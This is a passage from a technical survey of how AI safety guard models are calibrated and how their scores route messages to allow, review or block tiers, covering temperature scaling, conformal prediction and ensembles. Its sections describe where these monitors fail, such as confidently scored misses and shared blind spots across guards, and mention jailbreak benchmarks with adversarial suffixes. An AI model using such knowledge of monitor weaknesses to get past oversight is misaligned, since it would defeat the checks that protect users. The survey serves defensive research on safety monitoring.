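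These conditions are favourable because the two halves came from the same mix of benchmarks. The models are also general-purpose, and there is less evidence for dedicated guards. Na reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature, but that guard's scores were already well spread. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that temperature scaling also reduced the ECE of overconfident Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models.

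Liu and colleagues got smaller improvements with the three Llama Guards. They fitted each temperature on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training set and tested it on the test set. On prompts, the ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9% for the original Llama Guard and from 20.5% to 16.4% for Llama Guard 3. On responses, it fell by two or three points for each of the three guards. The fitting sample was small, and the researchers didn't allow temperatures above 5. Five of Hu's six models needed higher temperatures than that, so a wider search might have reduced the ECE further.

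### When the mistakes are mostly on one side

Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of almost 12% even after temperature scaling. The model flags 85% of harmless items, and scaling can lower the confidence scores of these false positives but can't move any of them below 0.5.

Shen shows that if a model's confidence is always above 50% but its accuracy is below 50%, temperature scaling cannot reduce its ECE below the difference between 50% and its accuracy. Shen asked eleven small language models to state their confidence on two multiple-choice tests, and this limit applied to 8 of the 22 combinations of model and test. One Gemma model with an accuracy of 25.5% had an ECE of 68.7% before scaling and 26.2% after.

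Platt scaling removes the limit by adding an offset:

new score = σ(a·z + b)

The operator fits both a and b by log loss. With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The same Gemma model's ECE fell to 3.0%. Another advantage of fitting on log-odds is that it leaves an already calibrated score unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0 (*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, 2026).

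Guards need an offset when their mistakes are mostly of one kind. Based on the error rates that Liu and colleagues published for WildGuardMix prompts, about 33% of the original Llama Guard's "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 7% of its "unsafe" verdicts. Temperature scaling always treats scores of 0.01 and 0.99 as equally trustworthy, and for this guard they probably aren't.

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.2 and b = 1. A band from 0.2 to 0.8 on the new scale then covers raw scores from about 0.000007 to 0.87. The band extends far into the scores of messages the guard called safe, where most of its mistakes are, and leaves out many messages the guard flagged with moderate confidence. If a is positive, the order of the unsafe scores stays the same, and the operator could again have set these cut-offs by hand. But an operator who had been reviewing the messages scored closest to 0.5 now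 gets different messages, and probably better ones. Simple recalibration can improve the choice of messages for review only in this way, and temperature scaling alone can't do it.

Isotonic regression is even more flexible, because it assumes only that the chance of harm doesn't fall as the raw score rises. The algorithm sorts the calibration messages by score. Wherever a higher-scoring group contains a smaller share of unsafe messages than the group below it, the algorithm merges the two and uses the merged group's share as the new score. If five messages, from lowest score to highest, are safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, their new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

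Isotonic regression merges distinct scores into ties, which is a serious drawback for graded review. In Shen's experiments, Platt scaling kept all the distinct confidence levels, while isotonic regression reduced them from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. Isotonic regression can also cause saturation, because every message that scores below the lowest-scoring unsafe message in the calibration set gets a new score of exactly 0. On ordinary traffic, that could be most messages.

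Isotonic regression also needs more data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* suggests at least 200 calibration examples. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that can block an action or ask the user to confirm it, had only 60. Its developers preferred Platt scaling because they expected it to be more stable than isotonic regression on such a small set, and it cut the system's ECE to 1.3%. But moving the two score cut-offs did not change the share of unsafe plans the system caught, so the better probabilities had little effect on safety there.

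More flexible methods don't always calibrate better. For one of Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, scaling with a single temperature lowered the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression, which is more flexible, lowered it only to 5.0%.

### Shifting scores without labels

Two other methods estimate an offset without any labelled messages. Contextual calibration runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the result as the guard's bias. It divides each label's probability by the probability that label got on the blank input, then rescales the two to sum to one. In log-odds, this means subtracting the blank input's value:

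new log-odds = z − z_blank

WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so its log-odds of "unsafe" are −5.3. Contextual calibration therefore adds 5.3 to every prompt's log-odds, and any prompt with a raw score above 0.005 becomes "unsafe". The permissive Aegis guard gives a blank prompt close to even odds, so calibration barely changes its scores.

Liu and colleagues seem generous in calling the method impressively effective on prompts. It lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards that can judge prompts, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so any method that pushes scores towards "unsafe" does well on them. Without those two, the method makes the average slightly worse for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. On OpenAI's moderation set, which is mostly harmless,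 it raised Llama Guard 2's ECE from 13.7% to 39.4%.

Batch calibration estimates a guard's bias as its average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled messages, which assumes that about half the batch is unsafe. Every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is harmful, so Llama Guard 3 was right to flag nearly all of them, but batch calibration treated this as bias and raised its ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. Average ECE on prompts rose for all six guards.

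Live traffic would cause the opposite problem. If a guard's average score is 0.01 because nearly all messages are harmless, batch calibration turns a raw score of 0.01 into 0.5, and the guard would then flag every message that scored above its average. Neither method changes the order of the scores or their spread in log-odds. To correct an offset, an operator would do better to label a few hundred messages and use Platt scaling.

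### Good calibration on average, bad scores on unsafe messages

A guard can have a low ECE and still score unsafe messages poorly. For example, if 2 in 1,000 messages are unsafe, a guard that gives every message a score of 0.002 is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but it assigns each unsafe message a 99.8% probability of being safe.

Hu's figures include real examples. Besides the ECE on all items together, Hu calculated it separately for harmful and harmless items, before any temperature scaling:

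| Model | All items | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

OLMo and the larger Qwen model look equally good in the first column, but OLMo's error on harmful items is almost four times as large, and it misses 54% of them. Llama-3.1-8B is nearly perfectly calibrated on harmful items, because it flags almost everything, but it is extremely overconfident on harmless ones.

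The pooled figure doesn't show OLMo's problem because ECE groups items by confidence, regardless of the verdict. A group at 80% confidence can contain harmless items that the model nearly always gets right and harmful ones that it usually gets wrong. The model is then underconfident about the harmless items and overconfident about the harmful ones, and the two errors partly cancel.

Temperature scaling can make overconfidence on harmful items and underconfidence on harmless ones cancel more completely. OLMo judges 90% of harmless items and 46% of harmful ones correctly, or 68% overall. If a temperature lowers its average confidence to 68% on both kinds, the pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, but the model is still 22 points overconfident on harmful items and 22 points underconfident on harmless ones. Hu doesn't report these separate figures after scaling, but something like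 this must happen, because a temperature can't change any of OLMo's verdicts.

Separate figures for harmful and harmless items can mislead, because even a perfectly calibrated guard, like the one that always outputs 0.002, can look bad on them. A fairer check is to group messages by score instead of confidence and compare each group's average score with the share of its messages that are unsafe. This keeps misses at the low end separate from false alarms at the high end. For the original Llama Guard, it would show that "safe" verdicts are much less reliable than "unsafe" ones.

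## Can conformal prediction set review tiers with a guarantee?

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set cut-offs that keep the error rate on new messages below a chosen limit. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated. But the limit applies only to errors, so a review band can meet it while holding no messages or all of them, and these are the only two possibilities when the guard is fully saturated.

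### From calibration messages to a set of labels

Conformal prediction gives each message a set of labels instead of a single verdict. The operator chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability "coverage". The name "label coverage" avoids confusion with the coverage in risk-coverage curves, which is a different quantity.

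Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside n labelled messages that played no part in training the guard.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the guard assigned to the correct label. A score near 1 means that the guard was confidently wrong.
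3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new message, include every label whose nonconformity score would be at most q.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the n calibration messages and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if traffic changes after calibration. If it holds and there are no ties, the new message's nonconformity score is equally likely to land in any of n + 1 positions among the others, so the chance that it lands at or below position k is k/(n + 1).

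That is why the formula uses n + 1. With 10 calibration messages and a target of 90%, the ninth-lowest score would give a label coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives the tenth, which raises coverage to 10/11, or 91%. If the formula gives a position beyond n, every message gets every label. Avoiding this takes at least 19 calibration messages for a target of 95% and at least 999 for 99.9%.

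The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 calibration messages and a target of 90%, label coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%, and they consider about 1,000 enough for most purposes. They also point out that the guarantee would hold even if the guard's scores were random noise, although the sets would then be useless.

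### Two labels and three tiers

If p is the guard's score, the nonconformity score is 1 − p for the label "unsafe" and p for "safe". The prediction set therefore contains "unsafe" if p is at least 1 − q, and "safe" if p is at most q. An operator can allow messages whose set is {safe}, block those whose set is {unsafe}, and review those whose set contains both labels or neither.

The same q never produces both empty sets and sets with two labels, apart from a possible tie at exactly 0.5. If q is above 0.5, messages that score between 1 − q and q get both labels. If q is below 0.5, messages that score between q and 1 − q get no label. Either way, this band of scores is symmetric around 0.5.

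A calibration message has a nonconformity score below 0.5 exactly when the guard classified it correctly. If the coverage target is below the guard's accuracy, q is therefore below 0.5 and messages in the band get empty sets, while a target above the accuracy gives them sets with both labels.

Take an invented guard with well-spread scores that labels 919 of 999 calibration messages correctly and 80 incorrectly:

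| Target | Position | q | Review band | Set in the band | Messages in the band | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | empty | 34 | 15 |
| 95% | 950 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 | both labels | 100 | 31 |

The guarantee means something different in each row. At 95%, a set lacks the correct label only when the guard's label is wrong and no one reviews it, so the guarantee limits automatic mistakes. There are 49 of these among the 999 messages. At 90%, an empty set also lacks the correct label, and the 65 automatic mistakes and 34 empty sets together make up the permitted 10%. This guard could meet the 90% target with no review, since it is right 92% of the time.

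Even at 95%, the 5% limit applies to automatic mistakes as a share of all messages, including those that people review. Among the 899 messages that the guard decides alone, 5.5% are wrong. If half of all messages went to review, the same limit would allow a 10% error rate among the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) draws this distinction and aims to control the error rate among the answers that a system gives.

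With a two-label guard and the nonconformity score above, an empty set only means that p is close to 0.5 and the coverage target is below the guard's accuracy. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats an empty set as a sign that an input is too unusual to belong to any class, but here even a very unusual message will usually get the set {unsafe} if it scores 0.99.

### Nothing or everything

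Now suppose the guard makes the same 80 mistakes but is fully saturated, so every score is exactly 0 or 1. The 919 messages it gets right have a nonconformity score of 0 and the 80 it gets wrong have a score of 1, so q can only be 0 or 1.

| Target | Position | q | Sets | Share reviewed | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 0 | the guard's own label | 0% | 92% |
| 91.9% | 919 | 0 | the guard's own label | 0% | 92% |
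| 92% | 920 | 1 | both labels | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 950 | 1 | both labels | 100% | 100% |

A 90% coverage target sends reviewers no messages, so all the mistakes go through, while a 95% target sends them every message. The guarantee holds in both cases, and no target in between sends reviewers only some of the messages.

Extreme scores are an obstacle to conformal prediction only when they are tied. If the guard's log-odds still differ, the operator can use them to compute nonconformity, for example by taking minus the log-odds of the correct label. If q is 6, every message with log-odds between −6 and 6 gets both labels and goes to review. The operator could have set this band by hand, but the conformal method determines how wide it should be.

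Some versions of conformal prediction break ties at random, which brings label coverage down to almost exactly the target. With the saturated guard, raising label coverage from 92% to 95% means adding the correct label to three-eighths of the sets that lack it. The method can't identify those sets, so it adds a second label to about three-eighths of all messages at random. On a service with a million messages a day, that is 375,000 reviews, which catch only three-eighths of the mistakes. With a target of 90%, random tie-breaking instead gives an empty set to about 2% of messages. In both cases, the operator could get an equally good review queue by picking messages at random.

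*ConformalGuard* shows how a less extreme shortage of distinct scores affects review tiers. The paper used three models to detect phishing and spam in public email datasets. BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, produced 1,176 distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were prompted to write out a probability, produced only 11 and 10.

The researchers compared each new email with 2,000 legitimate ones and computed

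p-value = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / 2,001

A low p-value means that few legitimate emails look as suspicious. The system clears an email if the p-value is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst if it is between 0.01 and 0.10, sends it to a specialist if it is between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it at 0.005 or below. At most 10% of legitimate emails should therefore reach the analyst or a stricter tier. When most traffic is harmless, this also roughly limits the reviewers' workload. Operators need such a limit, and label coverage doesn't provide one.

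Subtracting the paper's results at neighbouring cut-offs gives the share of unwanted and legitimate emails in each tier:

| Tier | BERT: unwanted / legitimate | Claude Sonnet 4: unwanted / legitimate | GPT-4o: unwanted / legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 99.2% / 0.3% | 72.9% / 0.2% | 56.4% / 0.1% |
| Specialist | 0.3% / 0.3% | 14.6% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Analyst | 0.5% / 9.1% | 9.5% / 5.2% | 38.9% / 6.6% |
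| Clear | 0% / 90.3% | 3.0% / 94.0% | 4.7% / 93.3% |

With GPT-4o, the specialist tier is empty because none of the model's ten values falls between the two cut-offs, and the analyst gets 39% of all unwanted emails. BERT assigns emails to every tier, but it separates unwanted from legitimate emails so well that almost all the emails the analyst reads are legitimate.

With a single cut-off meant to flag 1% of legitimate emails, random tie-breaking raised the share of unwanted emails GPT-4o caught from 56% to 80%. But the decision on 17% of emails then depended on a random number, and two runs disagreed on 7% of them. An analyst would find it hard to explain why the system stopped one email and let an identical one through.

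Conformal cut-offs were still safer than ordinary ones. With Claude, an ordinary cut-off tuned on separate validation data to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0%, while the conformal cut-off flagged 0.8%. However, the conformal cut-off caught only 87.5% of unwanted emails, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary one. The paper acknowledges that anyone with the test labels could have found the same cut-off on the raw scores, because the conformal method doesn't improve the order of the scores.

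### Temperature scaling first makes no difference

Using temperature scaling to spread out a saturated guard's scores before applying conformal prediction leaves every prediction set unchanged when there are two labels and the nonconformity score is the one above.

Let m be the log-odds of a label, which is z for "unsafe" and −z for "safe". Temperature scaling divides every m by T, which preserves their order, so the same calibration message determines q at any temperature. If the correct label of that message has log-odds m*, a new message's set contains every label for which m/T ≥ m*/T. This is equivalent to m ≥ m*, so the set doesn't depend on T.

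Rounding is the one exception, because scaling the logits first can prevent some ties, as working with log-odds does.

With more than two labels, a new temperature can change the sets, because the probability of one label depends on the logits of all the others, and so the calibration messages can be reordered. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) reports the effect on image classifiers with a label coverage target of 90%. For a network that sorts pictures into 100 categories, temperature scaling changed the average set size under the standard score only slightly, from 1.62 labels to 1.57.

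They also tried an adaptive score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one. With this score, temperature scaling increased the average set size from 5.31 labels to 9.14, but it also made label coverage more even across categories. In the worst-served 5% of categories, coverage missed the target by an average of 9.0 percentage points, down from 12.6. An operator whose guard chooses among many harm categories should therefore test temperature scaling and conformal prediction together, since better calibration can produce larger and less useful sets.

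### A 95% promise can miss every unsafe message

The basic guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all messages. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the problem with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the sets always contain the correct label for the first group and never for the second, overall label coverage is still exactly 90%.

Safety traffic is far more lopsided. The invented service in the first section gets a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are unsafe. A 95% coverage target allows 50,000 sets to omit the correct label, five times the number of unsafe messages. A guard that labelled everything "safe" would therefore meet the target, with a label coverage of 99%.

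That service's two classifiers are each 99.6% accurate, so at a 95% target their prediction sets contain one label or none. Sets with both labels appear only at targets above 99.6%. For the classifier with spread scores, a 99.8% target gives a review band from roughly 0.30 to 0.70, which contains 5,000 messages and half of the 4,000 mistakes. For the saturated classifier, even the widest band short of the extremes leaves 3,700 mistakes outside, for a label coverage of 99.63%. With scores stored to three decimals, any higher target puts all million messages under review.

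A target of 99.8% still permits 2,000 automatic mistakes a day. Those could include all 1,000 unsafe messages that the spread classifier misses before review, in which case one unsafe message in ten would get through.

### Setting separate limits for misses and false alarms

Class-conditional conformal prediction avoids this problem by calibrating each label separately. The operator applies the four steps once to unsafe calibration messages only, which gives a lower cut-off L, and once to harmless ones only, which gives an upper cut-off U. The set contains "unsafe" if the score is at least L, and "safe" if it is at most U. When L is below U, this produces the three tiers directly:

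- Allow messages that score below L.
- Review messages that score from L to U.
- Block messages that score above U.

The cut-offs no longer have to be symmetric, and each has its own error limit. Suppose the operator has 199 unsafe calibration messages and wants to allow at most 5% of unsafe messages without review. L is then the tenth-lowest of those 199 scores. If the operator also has 999 harmless calibration messages and wants to block at most 1% of harmless messages without review, U is the tenth-highest of those 999 scores.

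Once an operator fixes both error limits, the number of messages between the two cut-offs depends on how well the guard ranks messages, and the operator has to accept whatever review queue results. If L comes out above U, the prediction sets between them are empty. A single cut-off anywhere between U and L then meets both limits, so no review is necessary.

Separate calibration doesn't solve the problem of a saturated guard. If 10% of unsafe messages score 0 and the operator wants to miss at most 5%, L has to be 0. The system then can't allow any message without review, even the harmless ones that score 0.

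Calibrating on only one label guarantees a limit on only one kind of mistake. Angelopoulos and Bates, for example, used non-toxic comments to set a toxicity classifier's cut-off, with a target of at most 10% false alarms. The system caught 70% of toxic comments, but the method did not guarantee that figure. Limiting misses requires calibrating on harmful messages. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calibrates only on malicious conversations, so its guarantee limits the share of attacks that succeed.

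Harmful examples are scarce in ordinary traffic. If 2 in 1,000 messages are unsafe, an operator would have to label about 100,000 random messages to find 199. Most operators would probably collect harmful prompts in other ways, such as paying people to attack the system, and the guarantee would then apply to prompts like those.

The limit on the miss rate also holds only on average over calibration sets, and with a small set the true rate can be well above it. With 199 unsafe messages and a limit of 5%, a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates implies a true miss rate between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 5% can use an exact binomial bound, which lowers L so that four of the 199 calibration messages fall below it instead of nine, and sends more messages to review.

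### When some misses are worse than others

Class-conditional sets treat every miss as equally bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to graded losses. For a lower cut-off L, the operator assigns each of the n unsafe calibration messages a loss between 0 and B and chooses the highest L for which

(total loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new unsafe message is then at most α. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the cut-off is the same as before. With 199 messages and α at 5%, the total loss can be at most 9, so up to nine messages may fall below L.

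But suppose the operator assigns a loss of 1 to each missed request for weapon instructions and 0.1 to each missed insult. The same limit then permits four missed weapon requests and 50 missed insults. The operator has to choose these weights, and how meaningful the guarantee is depends on them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method outside text moderation. In one experiment, a model marked growths in medical images, and the researchers allowed it to miss an average of 10% of the pixels showing growths. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, just under the limit.

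With a saturated guard, the method can't use as much of the allowed miss rate. The proof that the method isn't too cautious assumes that the loss has zero probability of jumping at any given cut-off. When many unsafe messages share a score of 0, raising L just above 0 adds all of their losses at once. If that exceeds the limit, L stays at 0, and the operator has to do the extra review needed for a miss rate of zero, even though the limit allows some misses.

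The loss must also never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Misses meet this condition, since lowering L can only reduce them, but the error rate among automatic decisions does not. Suppose a guard decides 100 messages alone and gets five wrong. If a wider band sends 20 of the correct decisions to review and none of the mistakes, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their procedure can fail by an arbitrary amount for such losses. One of their remedies replaces the loss at each cut-off with the worst loss at that cut-off or any more cautious one, which restores the guarantee but may require a lot of extra review.

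*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the original conformal risk control procedure still approximately controls non-monotone losses if the calibration set is large enough for the number of cut-offs being compared. An operator who wants to limit selective risk should therefore compare a few widely spaced cut-offs instead of thousands.

### Tests on language-model safety

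The closest test on guard models uses one cut-off instead of two. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored conversations as they unfolded and raised an alarm the first time a guard's probability of "safe" fell below the cut-off. They set the cut-off with conformal risk control or a stricter method that limits errors with high probability. The alarm could stop the answer or pass the case to a stronger model or a person.

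The researchers tested the method on two datasets. In the first, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving over several turns, and the researchers used Llama Guard to score the conversation after each turn. In the second, FineHarm, they scored single answers word by word with a small Qwen model trained on that dataset. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits on both datasets. The system caught nearly all the harmful answers in FineHarm, but it never caught as many as 80% of the harmful conversations in the first dataset.

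Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the guards, since only the Qwen model was trained for the task. Saturation could produce a similar ceiling, because a cut-off that catches harmful conversations the guard confidently scores as safe would also flag many harmless ones. The results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, guards with the same guarantee on false alarms can have very different miss rates.

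The researchers also limited misses instead of false alarms, but only when checking solutions to mathematics problems. Misses stayed within the limit, but false alarms were common when the limit was low. False alarms were more common for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26%.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers a certificate for a chatbot's answers. The system checks each claim as the chatbot writes it, and goes back to rewrite the claim if a guard rates it too risky. Kang, Chen and Li tested it on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another benchmark of attempts to make chatbots misbehave, and gave the prompts added text optimised to defeat the chatbot's safeguards. With a risk limit of 0.10, the measured risk stayed below the limit in every configuration they tested.

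However, these experiments measure risk as the probability of "unsafe" that a guard, such as Llama Guard 3, assigns to an answer. A harmful answer that the guard scores at 0.001 therefore counts as almost harmless. Such confident misses lower the certified risk, so with a saturated guard, a system could be certified even if it produces many such answers. An operator who wants a limit on actual harm needs calibration answers labeled by humans.

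*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal methods to measure the risk of a prompt instead of an answer. The method estimates how many times a chatbot can answer a prompt before it produces something unsafe, and calculates a lower bound on that number that holds for, say, 90% of prompts. The paper suggests stronger checks for prompts with a low bound.

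This approach could help an operator with a saturated guard, because it needs only a yes-or-no verdict on each sampled answer. A prompt that leads to an unsafe answer once in five attempts is riskier than one that does so once in 5,000, even if the guard scores every answer at exactly 0 or 1. But collecting the calibration data requires sampling many answers per prompt, and any unsafe answer the guard misses makes the prompt look safer than it is.

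## Do ensembles produce useful disagreement?

An ensemble runs several models on the same message and combines their scores. This can pick out mistakes that rescaling a single score cannot, by moving them into the middle band, but only if the models disagree about them. Language models often make the same mistakes, so many errors stay at the extremes. Running the same guard several times finds even fewer of them.

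### What a second score adds

Suppose a guard gives two messages log-odds of 12, and one of them is harmless. Temperature scaling changes both scores equally, so they stay tied. A second guard can separate them by adding information that the first guard's scores don't contain. If it gives the harmful message log-odds of 12 and the harmless one −12, the average probabilities are about 1.0 and 0.5, and the harmless message goes to review.

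If five members are all saturated, their average score is simply the share that say "unsafe", so it can only be close to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It also matters what the operator averages. This table assumes that every member gives log-odds of either 12 or −12:

| Members that say "unsafe" | Average of the scores | Score from the average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.999994 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9993 |
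| 3 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0007 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.000006 |

An operator who wants a middle band should average the classifiers' scores rather than their log-odds, because averaging the log-odds puts a four-to-one vote back near 0 or 1. Even then, an operator relying on votes alone can only choose between reviewing the three-to-two splits and reviewing every message with any disagreement.

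Disagreement is also less useful than it looks if the members share mistakes. Suppose five guards each make 4,000 mistakes a day on a million messages. If the mistakes were independent, the guards would disagree on about 19,800 messages a day, and the majority would be wrong less than once a day. If instead all five make the same 3,000 mistakes, and each makes another 1,000 that no other guard makes, they disagree on 5,000 messages. Four of the five guards are right on each of these, so the majority vote is already correct and reviewers find nothing to fix. The 3,000 shared mistakes still score 0 or 1, so they never reach the reviewers. Reviewing disagreements improves on a majority vote only when most members are wrong and at least one is right.

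### Five copies of one pretrained model

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard method for building ensembles of neural networks. They trained several networks, usually five, on the same data and averaged the probabilities. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the examples. On ImageNet, a large photo-classification test, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made results worse in their experiments. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from.

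Developers of guard models can't easily copy this approach, because few can afford to pretrain five language models. Their ensemble members usually start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune them while training few weights. It freezes each large weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.4% of the original number. Five members can therefore share one copy of the large model and store only their own corrections.

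The evidence on whether ensemble members differ enough to disagree usefully is mixed, and comes from tasks other than moderation. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions made it more accurate but overconfident when it was wrong. An ensemble of these fine-tuned models improved both accuracy and calibration. It also did better than an ensemble that varied only the last layer, which suggests that members need to differ in more than that layer.

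*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) tested five-member ensembles on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensemble clearly reduced overfitting on the commonsense set, but on two sets from the MMLU exam it did not differ significantly from a single member. The members became more overconfident in wrong answers as training continued. If the members of a guard ensemble behave the same way, longer training will leave fewer intermediate scores except where the members disagree outright.

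Better calibration doesn't prove that the members disagree usefully. In most experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single model with LoRA was better calibrated than an ordinary ensemble of 16 networks. Part of the benefit of a LoRA ensemble may therefore come from training fewer weights, which an operator can do with a single model.

### Models from different companies

An operator can instead combine guards that different companies built from different language models, but these models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Errors matched more often between models from the same company,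 and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. An operator who replaces weaker guards with more accurate ones may therefore lose some of the disagreement.

This measure doesn't work for a two-label guard, because two guards that are both wrong about a message always give the same wrong label. The useful question is how often they are wrong about the same message. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two guards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of unsafe messages, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

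share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one guard misses 10% of harmful inputs and another misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 2.5%, so the weaker guard disagrees with the better one on only about half of the better one's misses.

Gorbett and colleagues measured such overlaps in 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. They tested the models' own answers and two kinds of probe that read a model's internal activity. In an average pair of probes, the weaker probe caught only 39% to 43% of the false statements that the better one accepted.

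Pairing models from different families helped very little. With one kind of probe, it reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, yet the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some of the models that appeared only in mixed-family pairs were less accurate. Without those models, the share was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed-family pairs. The models' own error rates matter at least as much as their correlation, so pairing a guard with a less accurate one from another company can work worse than pairing it with a good one from the same company.

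*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) raises a related concern about products that add a guard model and several probes to one chatbot. Most of these safeguards share no training data, but they all protect the same chatbot, and only measurement can show whether they fail together.

### Larger panels and longer queues

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much nine models from seven families add to one another. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k models, the panel is worth

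effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and five are equivalent to almost 2.0. Adding more models cannot raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Human annotators provided 5.8 votes by the same measure, so a person may add more independent judgment than another model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

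The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). But a reviewer also needs to know how often at least one model dissents when the majority is wrong, which we can estimate from Kohli's figures. The majority was wrong on 280 items, including about 29 of the 319 on which the panel was unanimous. Reviewing every item on which the models disagreed would therefore catch about 251 of the 280 mistakes, or 90%.

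However, the panel disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Choosing 681 items at random would catch 68% of the mistakes, so disagreement is only modestly better than random selection at finding them. Kohli chose a third of the items from those that most divided the human annotators, and a panel of guards would agree far more often on ordinary traffic.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, well below the best model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. At least one model therefore had the right answer in about 90% of the cases where the majority was wrong, but a reviewer would still have to work out which model to believe.

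### Running the same guard again

Sampling several answers from one model is the simplest kind of ensemble, but it is usually a poor one. If the model gives its label immediately, each sampled answer is a random draw from the label probability, so an operator who can read that probability learns nothing from the draws. If the probability of "unsafe" is 0.99, all five sampled answers agree 95% of the time. At 0.90, they agree 59% of the time.

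Hu tested this by drawing five answers per item from each of the six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*. The table compares two ways of choosing items for review, using the average error rate of each over all levels of coverage. If a signal were useless, this average would equal the error rate without review.

| Model | Error rate without review | Agreement among five answers | Token probability |
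|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 19.0% | 9.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 23.2% | 13.7% |
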